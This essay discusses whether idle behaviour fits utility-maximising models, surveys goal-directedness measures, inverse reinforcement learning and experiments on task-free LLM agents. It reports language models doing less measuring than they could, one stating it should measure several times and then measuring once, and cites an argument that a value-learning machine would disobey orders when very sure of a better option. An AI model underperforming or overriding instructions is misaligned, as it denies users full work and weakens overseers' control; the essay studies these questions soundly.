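Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument but thinks it misses what matters, which is whether treating a system as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. One reason it might be best is that it saves effort. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it would be easier to ask what she would play if she wanted to win.

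A description without a utility function might also be shorter. A program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that used the trivial utility function would have to model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement and pick the movement the function ranks highest. It would be much longer and no more accurate. The trivial function is also useless for predicting anything in advance, because nobody can fill in its details until the robot has moved.

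By this standard, a utility function is worth using for only some of what the woman does. Her concern for her son predicts how she would respond to many different events, and a list of separate reactions would be longer and less reliable. But "she fiddles with whatever is in reach" predicts what she does with the moss as well as any utility function would, and it is shorter.

In a comment on Fernandez's essay, Shah replied that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to inferring that a system is dangerous because it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal. It also shows that the standard depends on what the observer knows, which Fernandez accepts. He says disagreements about the length of a description are at least limited, since changing the programming language changes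 the length by no more than a fixed amount. That limit is reassuring for a long record of behaviour, but for half an hour of scraping moss, the fixed amount could easily be larger than the difference between the two descriptions.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace objects that an observer can make behaviour look coherent when the agent isn't. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple are enjoying sitting there. The second couple are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car moves, but the second couple have a reason to settle their disagreement, and when they do they will probably drive off.

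Grace thinks a single mind can be in conflict with itself, like two people who keep taking the wheel from each other and don't get far towards either destination. An agent with conflicting preferences wastes things it cares about. This gives the agent or its makers a reason to remove the conflict, and gives more consistent agents an advantage over it. She expects the resulting agent to pursue its goals more forcefully, because its preferences would no longer work against each other.

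The cars illustrate how idle people can differ. A student who sits in front of an unwritten essay, wanting both to finish it and to avoid it, is like the second couple. Pressure towards coherence might make him write the essay or drop it. The woman on the step is like the first couple, and nothing in Grace's argument suggests that she should get up. Coherence tends to remove conflict and waste, and her contented half-hour of idleness may involve neither.

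Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that humans still make inconsistent choices between certain gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. In the discussion under her essay, she and Shah found that they agreed on most points. Grace distinguished weakly having goals, which means being drawn towards something at least sometimes, from strongly having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Both accept that coherence can push an agent from weak goals to strong ones, but Shah objects that it can't give goals to an agent that has none. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary Grace wrote after the exchange, finds some pressure towards goals only where an agent is already minimally goal-directed. The pressure applies to people, since they have goals, but it gives them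 a reason to stop dithering rather than to stop resting.

Another defence of coherence arguments appeals to selection. Evolution and AI training both reward results, so they should weed out agents that run in circles or prefer one exact sequence of twitches. This is plausible, but it depends mainly on the assumption about what gets rewarded. Selection can also favour idleness, since an animal that rests when nothing is worth doing will usually outlive one that never stops.

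Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, made a more basic objection under Grace's essay. He doubts that anyone knows what it means for a real agent to be a maximiser on the inside, and he compares utility to a character's health points in a computer game. Health points are well defined within the game and are related to real health, but nobody can say exactly how. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a proof that doctors should use health points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with that decision, but warned that anyone who tried to build the artificial liver with the most health points would overlook how livers work. By this analogy, a utility function might help predict how many hours people work, but using one to explain what an idle mind does on a doorstep could mean overlooking how the mind works.

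*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the starting point of the debate. It denies that any theorem shows that an agent must either be representable as maximising expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another it could have chosen. Expected utility theory requires an agent to rank every pair of options, so an agent that doesn't could be an exception. The woman on the step may be like this. If she were exactly indifferent between watching the cat and scraping the moss, a penny for scraping would be enough to make her prefer it. If she doesn't rank the two at all, a penny might make no difference.

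That would be a real departure from expected utility theory, and it is probably the best way for idleness to count against the theory. But it would be hard to test, because a woman stops being idle once she starts weighing offers of pennies.

### When stopping is the best choice

Idleness can also be exactly what a utility function recommends, even one that says something definite. Suppose that h hours of work in a day bring a benefit of 6√h and cost h in effort. The agent then maximises

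6√h − h.

After h hours of work, further work adds benefit at a rate of 3/√h per hour and cost at a rate of 1 per hour. These rates are equal when h = 9, so the agent does best by working 9 hours and staying idle for the other 15. If the benefit were 2h instead, each hour would add 2 in benefit and 1 in cost, so the agent would do best by working all 24 hours.

| Hours worked | Benefit 6√h, minus cost | Benefit 2h, minus cost |
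|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 24 | 5.4 | 24 |

A maximiser can sit on a step. People who think otherwise are probably imagining the last column, where the benefit of work never levels off, but for many maximisers it does. The benefit doesn't have to stop growing altogether for the agent to stop working. In the middle column, 16 hours of work still bring more benefit than 9, but the extra hours cost more than they add. Fatigue can have the same effect. If h hours of work bring a benefit of 2h at a cost of h²/8, so that each hour is harder than the last, the agent stops after 8 hours. If work has no cost, even the agent in the middle column works all day.

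Unlike the trivial function, this one makes predictions that could be false. If the benefit falls by a third, to 4√h, the agent should cut its working day from 9 hours to 4. If someone kept working 9 hours whatever the benefit, that would be evidence against the model.

The function explains why the agent isn't working in the tenth hour, but not what the agent does instead, because the function has no terms for cats or moss. A defender could add a term for each, and some additions would be reasonable. If the woman always moves her chair into the sun, sunshine belongs in the function. But a defender who adds a new term after each thing the woman does will end up with the trivial function again.

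### The cost of deliberation

Thinking also takes time and effort, and the same reasoning shows when to stop. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked language models to estimate the height of a block from measurements that were typically wrong by about a tenth of its height. The models could measure as often as they liked, but each extra measurement tended to improve the estimate by less than the one before.

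For a block 8 cm high, one measurement has a typical error of 0.8 cm. Averaging n measurements reduces this to 0.8/√n, so four measurements halve the error and sixteen quarter it. Suppose taking each measurement is as undesirable as an error of 0.05 cm. The total to minimise is then 0.8/√n + 0.05n, which is 0.85 for one measurement, 0.6 for four and 1.0 for sixteen. Four is the best number, so a fifth measurement would waste the agent's time.

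Deliberation often has diminishing returns. The first ten minutes spent choosing a holiday rule out the places that are too expensive or too hot, and by the tenth hour, more thought rarely changes anything. When further thought about the holiday isn't worth the effort and nothing else is worth concentrating on, the best policy may be to let the mind drift. Drifting takes little effort, and it may do some good if the brain replays useful memories during it.

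This explains why an agent would let its mind drift, but not where its mind goes. If all the passenger's possible thoughts on the train are worth about the same, then every sequence of them is optimal, and her utility function doesn't explain why she thinks of the teacher rather than the boiler. Rajcic and Søgaard give an extreme example of a mouse whose goal is to reach a black hole, which it will do whichever way it turns.

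A defender might answer that a maximiser would choose the most valuable idle thought, but the passenger would then have to compare thoughts, which is the effort that drifting was supposed to save her. She could instead rely on a process that takes little effort and tends to bring up useful thoughts, such as association or Klinger's emotional response to cues, and a maximiser might well benefit from such a process. But to predict her next thought, an observer would need to know how the process works, and the utility function would add little.

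### Agents and devices

A utility function can predict some of what a person does much better than the rest, which suggests treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this by comparing two explanations of the same behaviour. A triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. If it is an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with some mistakes. If it is a device, it chooses each move by reacting to what is in front of it and which way it last moved. They give the two explanations equal probability at the start and then apply Bayes's rule:

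P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each explanation assigns to the triangle's moves. A lower number means a better prediction.

| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
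| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the difference of about 6.9 means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. Random movement is much less decisive, because it is almost as hard to predict from reactions as from goals. Someone who paces the same loop round her garden would therefore look more like a device than someone who roams unpredictably, even though roaming seems more aimless.

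The triangle that changes its mind counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allow for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, its score as an agent is 92.1, and it is better explained as a device. Carruthers compares a wandering mind to a stroll round a garden with one small goal after another. With the same allowance, such a stroller could still count as an agent, provided she kept each goal long enough that several of her steps could be predicted from it.

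The comparison also depends on which goals the observer lists. Orseau and colleagues list only the four balloons, so a triangle that wanted to run in circles would count as a device. They mention that someone might say a triangle that follows the walls wants to avoid them, but a simple rule to turn when a wall is in front explains the same path without assuming the triangle wants anything.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

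The measure that MacDermott and colleagues applied to the mouse in the corridor takes the log probability of a move under the goal and subtracts its log probability under random choice. If an agent makes several decisions, the measure adds up these differences, and a decision between n options can add at most log n.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial utility function by measuring goals over chosen features of the world that exclude the agent's own actions. If actions could count as outcomes, every agent that behaves predictably, including the twitching robot, would get the highest possible score. They say another solution would be to penalise complicated utility functions.

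An agent can also score low because its goal is easy to reach. Suppose the woman can sit in any of four places and wants to be in the sun. If only one place is sunny and she always chooses it, she scores log 4, or 1.39. If three are sunny and she chooses equally among them, each has a predicted probability of 1/3 given her goal, and she scores log 4 − log 3, or 0.29. If all four are sunny, she scores 0. She gets what she wants in every case, but her score falls as more places are sunny because her choices give less evidence of her goal.

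MacDermott and colleagues found this effect in a simulation where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the best possible agent's score for that goal fell. But the score stayed high when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fitted its path better than the real one.

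### Agents that do less than they could

Everitt and colleagues separate an agent's willingness from its ability. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance the agent is capable of − random performance),

which is 1 if the agent makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance. In March and April 2025 they tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one task the models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and they needed to measure the blocks to find out which were tallest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most fell short of a full score. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, and then went ahead with one measurement of each.

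This might not be slacking, though it looks like it. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to balance the task against keeping answers short and finishing promptly, much as people weigh a task against saving their energy.

Leaving out such costs can give absurd results. If an observer counts only the benefit of work, the agent that works 9 hours a day achieves 18, when it could achieve 29.4 by working all 24 hours. An agent that picked its hours at random would average 19.6. The first agent therefore scores (18 − 19.6) / (29.4 − 19.6), or −0.16, which is slightly worse than chance, although it is a perfect maximiser and would score 1 if the observer included the cost.

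An agent can also fall short because something attracts it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports a test in which a language model had to reach a goal square in a maze that also contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. This need not mean that it wanted keys. Keys did open doors in another test, and the model may simply have learned from human writing that they are usually worth having. A person who idly picks up a stick may be responding to it in much the same way.

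### What idle behaviour would lower the score

Sitting still would not lower a person's score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Suppose that in each of 30 minutes the woman can stay on the step or leave, and she always stays. A utility function that gives her 1 for every minute on the step predicts this perfectly. She therefore scores 30 × 0.69, or about 21, which is the highest possible score and the same as she would get if her only goal were to be on the step.

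She would score low only if her behaviour varied in ways unrelated to any outcome on the observer's list. Given two seats, for example, she would choose the sunny one about half the time, even after someone moved it. If she chose it 80 per cent of the time, she would score 0.19, the same as the mouse that usually goes towards the cheese. In practice, idle people move out of draughts and into the sun, so few would score zero for comfort.

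She would also need an opportunity to affect the outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores zero for anything it can't influence, so the passenger on the train would score zero for seeing her brother abroad. The experiments in which students sat in a bare room without their phones have a milder form of this problem, because the students had few ways to show what they wanted.

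By Orseau and colleagues' comparison, idle behaviour is the strongest evidence against goals when it is regular and reactive. If the woman picked at whatever came within reach, and a short list of such reactions predicted what she did in the half-hour better than any goal did, she would look like a device.

Either result would apply only to the situations the observer had seen. In a half-hour when the woman's son is playing safely indoors and nothing she does affects him, she scores zero for his safety. If the observer had included a few afternoons when her son cried out, she would have scored close to the maximum on those.

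## Learning what people value from idle behaviour

Value learning usually starts from behaviour, and its standard methods assume that people are trying to get what they want while an AI system observes them. A system that learned the values of the woman on the step only from her quiet half-hour would miss her concern for her son, and might act on that mistake.

### Working back from behaviour to rewards

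In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the machine might do in each situation. The machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes someone's behaviour and has to work out which reward function that person is maximising. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

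Economists have long done something similar under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They explain that inferring rewards is harder than copying or summarising behaviour, but a reward function can predict what people will do in circumstances nobody has yet observed. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there was little record of how Danes behave when the tax is low. Economists estimated drivers' preferences under the high tax and used these to predict how drivers would respond to a lower one. The largest application so far used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

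Both examples suit the method. Someone driving to the dentist has a destination, and the route she picks is good evidence of what she cares about on the way there.

Ng and Russell noticed early on that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, the simplest being a constant. Suppose every action in every situation earns a reward of 1, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. The total is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10, whatever the person does, so driving to the dentist and lying on the sofa are both optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among the functions that fit, one that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

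This works well for the driver, who obviously cares where she ends up, but it may rule out the right answer for an idle person. If a man on a sofa really doesn't mind whether he stays there or gets up, a constant function describes his preferences accurately. Choosing the function with the widest margin would instead attribute to him a strong preference for staying on the sofa.

### The assumption of noisy choice

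People don't always choose the best option, so most current methods assume only that they choose better options more often. The usual rule is

P(a) = exp(β × r(a)) / Σ exp(β × r(b)),

where r(a) is the reward for option a and the sum runs over all the options b. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls this the most popular model of its kind in reward inference. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option.

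The exponential rule has several justifications. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) considers someone who settles for a reward that is good enough on average. If an observer knows only that average, the rule describes that person's choices without further assumptions. According to Rawat and Rust, economists derive the same formula by supposing that people always choose what is best for them, but partly for reasons the observer can't see. Machine learning researchers often derive it by adding a bonus for unpredictability, as if people liked varying their choices for its own sake, which Rawat and Rust doubt.

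Noisy choice avoids the problem of the constant function, because a person with constant rewards would pick every option equally often, and few people do. But it assumes that indifference looks random. An indifferent man stays on the sofa rather than getting up, reading for a minute, dusting a shelf and sitting down again. The economists' version fits him no better. It normally assumes that, given the observable situation, the hidden reasons for a choice are drawn independently in each period, but a hidden reason such as a sore back lasts all afternoon.

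### A hundred minutes at home

Suppose this man is at home for 100 minutes. He spends 60 of them on the sofa, 25 reading at his desk and 15 tidying. A machine treats each minute as a separate choice among the three. Under the exponential rule, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the machine can work backwards:

r(sofa) − r(reading) = (1/β) × ln(60/25).

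With β = 1 the difference is about 0.88, and the machine infers that he likes the sofa best. Now suppose that he had sat down to take off his shoes, and that for 50 of his 60 minutes on the sofa he was drifting and pursued nothing, not even the comfort of the sofa. If the machine leaves those minutes out, it has 10 minutes of sofa, 25 of reading and 15 of tidying.

| Activity | All minutes | Reward relative to reading | Without the drift | Reward relative to reading |
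|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 60 | +0.88 | 10 | −0.92 |
| Reading | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Tidying | 15 | −0.51 | 15 | −0.51 |

The sofa has gone from first place to last. Reading still ranks above tidying, because the drift affected neither. The machine doesn't have to leave out all 50 minutes to change the ranking. Leaving out more than 35 puts reading first, and leaving out more than 45 also puts the sofa last.

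The machine could count decisions instead of minutes, since a man who sits for an hour may have made only one decision, at the start. If he sat down twice, picked up his book five times and got up to tidy three times, counting decisions would rank reading first without any appeal to drift. This change is sensible for this record, but it gives a ten-second glance at a book the same weight as an evening spent reading it. The machine would still need a way to identify which moves were decisions.

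Changing β doesn't help, because the order stays the same for any positive value. With β = 0.5, the gap between the sofa and reading doubles to 1.75. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating how reliably people choose is particularly harmful to reward inference, and that estimating β from the person's own behaviour helps even with many systematic biases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this estimate requires some choices for which the machine already knows the rewards. The machine could pay the man for correct answers in a quiz and see how often he picks the right one, but it would learn little from this about how he came to be on the sofa.

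A more flexible approach lets β vary from one choice to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes this for people who compare pairs of answers from a language model, so that unreliable comparisons count for less but aren't discarded. In the sofa example, this approach would give each minute of drifting a weight between 0 and 1. Reading ranks first if the weight is below 0.3, and the sofa ranks last if it is below 0.1. Someone still has to choose the weight, because the man's movements don't determine it.

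### Why more watching would not settle it

Watching the man for a year, and seeing what he does when a friend calls or the house is cold, would not be enough for the machine to learn what he values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out the person's rewards from that alone.

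They describe a person as a pair, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns rewards into behaviour, including all the person's biases and lapses, so the behaviour is p(R). The observer knows the behaviour and wants to work out R. But for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly this behaviour from it. Here are four pairs that fit everything the man does.

| What he wants | How he gets from wants to behaviour |
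|---|---|
| Nothing | He would behave this way whatever he wanted |
| To do exactly what he does | He always takes the best option |
| To avoid exactly what he does | He always takes the worst option |
| Mostly to read | He chooses fairly well, but drifts when he is tired |

The second row is the trivial utility function again. Most people would dismiss the first three rows and accept something like the fourth. When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference counts against the fourth row. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Given a program for the man's behaviour, each of the first three pairs takes only another line or two, but the fourth has to specify when he gets tired, how much he drifts and what he would have done otherwise.

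Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible pair from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and acts against those wants. The exponential rule has a small version of this problem. Reversing the signs of β and of every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the machine ranks the sofa above tidying only because it treats β as positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a very short proof that any reward function can fit any behaviour. Their further claim that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest depends on using a reasonable programming language, which nobody knows how to define precisely. They only conjecture, for informal reasons, that sensible pairs are more complicated. One reason is that a full account of human bias would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for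 wine. Still, nobody has shown that simplicity picks out the sensible pair, which its defenders would need to do.

In a footnote they consider requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complicated, which would exclude the first three rows. They answer that one could divide the possible situations into two groups and treat the person as indifferent in one and a perfect maximiser in the other. This is nearly what the machine does when it leaves out 50 minutes of drift. But it could make the division anywhere, and treating the reading as drift and the sofa as deliberate would fit just as well.

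The result also limits what an observer can learn about the woman on the step from the afternoons when her son cries out. Her running to him is excellent evidence that she values his safety, as long as the observer assumes, as everyone does, that people don't run towards what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and say that people must share many of them, because they judge one another's wants all the time and often agree.

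Observing a person's reasoning might help show what they value. In one of their examples, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. Different reasoning leads her to the same move. Similarly, a record of the man's thoughts might show whether he was savouring the rest or had lost track of the time. They add that this works only if the observer already knows what the parts of someone's reasoning represent, which is much harder to know for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

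### Whether idle minutes should count

Leaving out the 50 minutes makes sense only if they don't express what the man values, and they may. Three men could have identical records for different reasons. The first has looked forward since Tuesday to doing nothing, the second meant to get up after ten minutes and kept failing to, and the third has a cold. Leaving out the 50 minutes seems right for the second man but would be a serious mistake for the first. For the third, it depends on whether the machine is meant to learn what he values today or in general.

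Neither policy is a safe default. A machine that counts every minute might cancel the second man's library card and make it easier for him to stay on the sofa. A machine that leaves out idle time might fill the first man's Saturdays with books and chores, on the grounds that this is what he really wants.

Turchin argues that anyone who wants to learn a person's true values has to ignore large classes of behaviour, such as sleepwalking and acts under hypnosis. He acknowledges that a machine would have no obvious reason to give sober people more weight than drunk ones, and that a list of people and states to ignore could lead to a kind of discrimination. Idle hours are harder to dismiss than sleepwalking because many people would defend them.

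Inaction can also come from conflict, as it did for Grace's couple who couldn't agree where to drive. Turchin gives the example of a dieter who badly wants a slice of cake but doesn't eat it, so her behaviour reveals neither her desire for the cake nor her desire to keep to her diet.

The machine may also be missing facts that the person had. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) study settings such as hospitals, where a doctor's decision can look poor because the record omits something she saw. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions optimal. A small change suggests that the person may have had a good reason. This could help with the man on the sofa if, say, he was listening for a delivery. With drift, the method might mislead by supplying a reason where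 there wasn't one.

### Asking people, and watching for regret

The obvious alternative is to ask the man, and some robots already do something like this. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people first demonstrate a task without guidance and may neglect some aspects of it. The robot then asks for further demonstrations that concentrate on those aspects, and its model treats the two sets differently because the first gives less evidence about what was neglected. In *BEAC* (2025), the person demonstrating a task can press a button to show whether she is exploring or carrying out the task, so the machine doesn't have to guess from her movements.

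A man at home could have such a button to press when he drifts. He would often fail to press it, since people don't always notice that their minds have wandered, and pressing it might end the drift. A machine could instead prompt him at random moments, as psychologists do, and ask whether he was doing what he wanted. His answers would be much better evidence of what he wants than the fact that he is on the sofa. But Turchin warns that an interviewer can draw almost any set of values out of a person by choosing the questions and their order.

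Armstrong's proposal, as Turchin and Denkenberger summarise it, is to assume that people's feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about their rewards. If the man says at bedtime that he wasted the afternoon, the machine should discount the 50 minutes as evidence of what he values, but it should count them if he says he needed that. This assumption is openly normative, and fairly attractive because it lets the machine tell apart the first two men with the same record.

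Turchin and Denkenberger object that a person might regret every choice, which would make regret uninformative. Such people are presumably rare. A more common problem is that people may regret idleness because they think they ought to have been busy. Students in the chocolate experiments seemed to need a justification for walking, and other people may need one for sitting still. A machine that relied on regret would then learn how the man thinks he ought to spend a Saturday. The absence of regret is also hard to interpret, because someone who drifts for an hour and never thinks of it again hasn't endorsed spending the hour that way.

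Armstrong also proposes defining a person's reward as the reward she believes she has. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that most people have nothing close to a complete picture of their own values. The man may know that he likes reading but have no view about the sofa.

### Models with several modes

A machine might identify idle drifting by itself if its model assumed that people switch between modes of behaviour. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network that processes a record of behaviour step by step and estimates which of several goals is active. They applied it to ten thirsty mice that had roamed a dark maze for seven hours. When the model had three modes, one reward function led towards the water, another led home, and a third covered exploration, in which the mice had no main target and chose their moves less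 decisively. The model predicted new stretches of behaviour better than earlier methods.

Sheng and colleagues also used recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. With four modes, the model separated approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making minor adjustments, a mode they labelled "idle".

This is about as close as recent value learning comes to modelling the man on the sofa. Researchers rarely model idle states, and those who allow for several modes usually give each one a reward function. Sheng and colleagues assume that every step is a noisy attempt to maximise one of the rewards, so they treat an operator in idle mode as someone who wants to make minor adjustments. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives every mode a reward function. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous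 Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) includes mice moving about freely and lets an animal's rewards change over time, but it always assigns the animal some reward.

Researchers also have to choose the number of modes. With the robot arm, the model's predictions kept improving as the number rose from two to six, but Sheng and colleagues described the four-mode version because the segments became too short to interpret when there were more. Their idle mode usefully describes the recordings, but with a different number of modes it might have merged with another or split in two.

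It would be easy to add a mode with no reward, in which a person just stays where he is. The man's totals wouldn't show how often he was in it. Let m be the share of time he spends drifting on the sofa, and suppose that otherwise he chooses the sofa with probability q. The model then predicts that he is on the sofa for a share

m + (1 − m) × q

of the time. With no drift and q = 0.6, this is 0.6. With m = 0.5 and q = 0.2, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, which is also 0.6. The predictions for reading and tidying can match as well, so the two accounts fit the totals equally well and rank the sofa first and last.

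The order of events would help a little. If the man sat down for two minutes after each chapter, and then once for 50 minutes, a model could learn that short and long spells on the sofa are different, but not which of them he values. Perhaps the short ones are a nervous habit and the long one is the best part of his week.

### Inferring values from other values

All of these methods use idle behaviour as evidence of what people value. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people can work out much of what others value without seeing them act on it. For example, he is confident that the French president's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as staying healthy.

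In his view, people value many things because they expect them to lead to something else. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is its value for its own sake, and each impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of some further outcome x. Suppose the man has a long drive tomorrow, and being alert for it is worth 5 to him and not being alert is worth 0. If an hour on the sofa raises his chance of being alert from 0.6 to 0.8, its impact is 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.

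A single utility function doesn't represent these connections. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding and miss that she wants to avoid flu. It could similarly conclude that a tired man resting on a sofa likes sofas, when he is resting so that he can drive safely.

This approach is a good answer to the worry that idle people show nothing of what they value. The man's wish to be free of scorpions is a standing value, and a machine can infer it from his other values even while he lies on the sofa. But the machine still has to learn those other values, which requires assumptions of its own. The approach also helps least with inferring the value of idleness itself. The second term of the formula captures the value of resting in order to drive safely, but if the man likes doing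 nothing for its own sake, that value is in r(o) and may not follow from anything else he cares about.

### Doing without human values

Turchin thinks AI safety needs more work on approaches that don't depend on human values, such as detailed models of whole brains, confining an AI system so that it can't affect the outside world, and limiting what it can do. He also suggests that commands may be a better basis than values. A machine that waits for a request doesn't have to infer what a person values from an afternoon they spent on the sofa.

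Limits of this kind avoid some of the damage from a wrong inference, but commands need interpretation too. If the man says "make sure I have a good Saturday", the machine still has to work out what he values. *The AI is the model*, a post on an alignment forum, shares Turchin's doubt that values exist as a separate object that a machine could extract, but reaches a different conclusion. A utility function over everything that might happen would be too large to write down, so a planner would have to keep consulting the machine's whole model of the person. The post concludes that designers should build knowledge of what people want into every part of an AI system. Those parts would presumably include the richer models of how people choose that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls for.

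In the comments on Turchin's essay, Armstrong asked how far his own research programme, which would combine a person's many partial preferences into one utility function, dealt with the essay's objections. Turchin said he was impressed but not convinced. He objected that the programme starts from one model of the mind when psychologists have others, and that a theory of values can be consistent and still be wrong, so it must be testable. He also feared that an AI system would need dangerous abilities to read preferences from the brain, and would need them before it had learned what people value. He would prefer the system to follow norms extracted from what people have written and otherwise do as it was told, for example bringing him tea without killing his cat.

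Armstrong agreed that different pictures of the mind could lead to different results, but asked whether either result would be dramatically wrong. His programme leaves many choices open, and he wanted the outcome to be acceptable whichever choices are made. He thought the two approaches would mostly agree about the tea. People like others to follow their orders, so a machine that had learned their preferences would disobey only if it was very sure of a clearly better option.

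This reply is fair when the possible results are close together, but the two rankings of the sofa are not close. A machine could still limit the harm by changing little about the man's Saturdays until it had more information.

Turchin's last point comes closest to idleness. He says he has no preference between tea and coffee until someone asks. He then makes one up, and it depends on how the question is worded. Armstrong answered that Turchin's tastes, general liking for pleasure and views about how to make such choices would settle the matter. That seems right for drinks, since a man who has always found coffee bitter won't usually ask for it because of the wording. It is less clear for the 50 minutes on the sofa. If the man on the sofa has never considered whether he likes sitting there, "Did you enjoy your rest?" and "Did you mean to sit there for an hour?" may get sincere answers that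 conflict.

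## How AI agents behave when given no task

Researchers cannot read an idle person's thoughts, but they can log every word that a language model writes. This lets them look for idleness in AI agents, which here means language models that run in a loop and can use tools such as a memory file. In experiments since 2025, agents given no task have mostly found something to do, but the experiments made it hard for them to do nothing.

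### Szeider's experiment

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In each cycle the agent could reason, use its tools and write a final response, which it received in the next cycle as a private note to itself. The tools let it store, search and delete memories, and send messages to a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations.

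All 18 runs fell into one of three patterns.

| What the agent did | Runs | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) | Designing an algorithm based on ant trails |
| Studied its own workings | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) | Predicting its own next action |
| Theorised about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) | Comparing its identity to the ship of Theseus |

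The agents that built projects set themselves tasks immediately. One of the o3 agents clearly adopted a goal. It began by outlining how ants find food by following scent trails, then thought of a "negative pheromone" that would mark routes to avoid. Over the next few cycles it turned this idea into an algorithm, analysed a small case mathematically and wrote a test program that it could not run. In the last cycle it checked the program by reasoning through it, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

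One Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its stored description of itself instead. It concluded that its individual actions were hard to predict, and the next time it predicted only the type of action.

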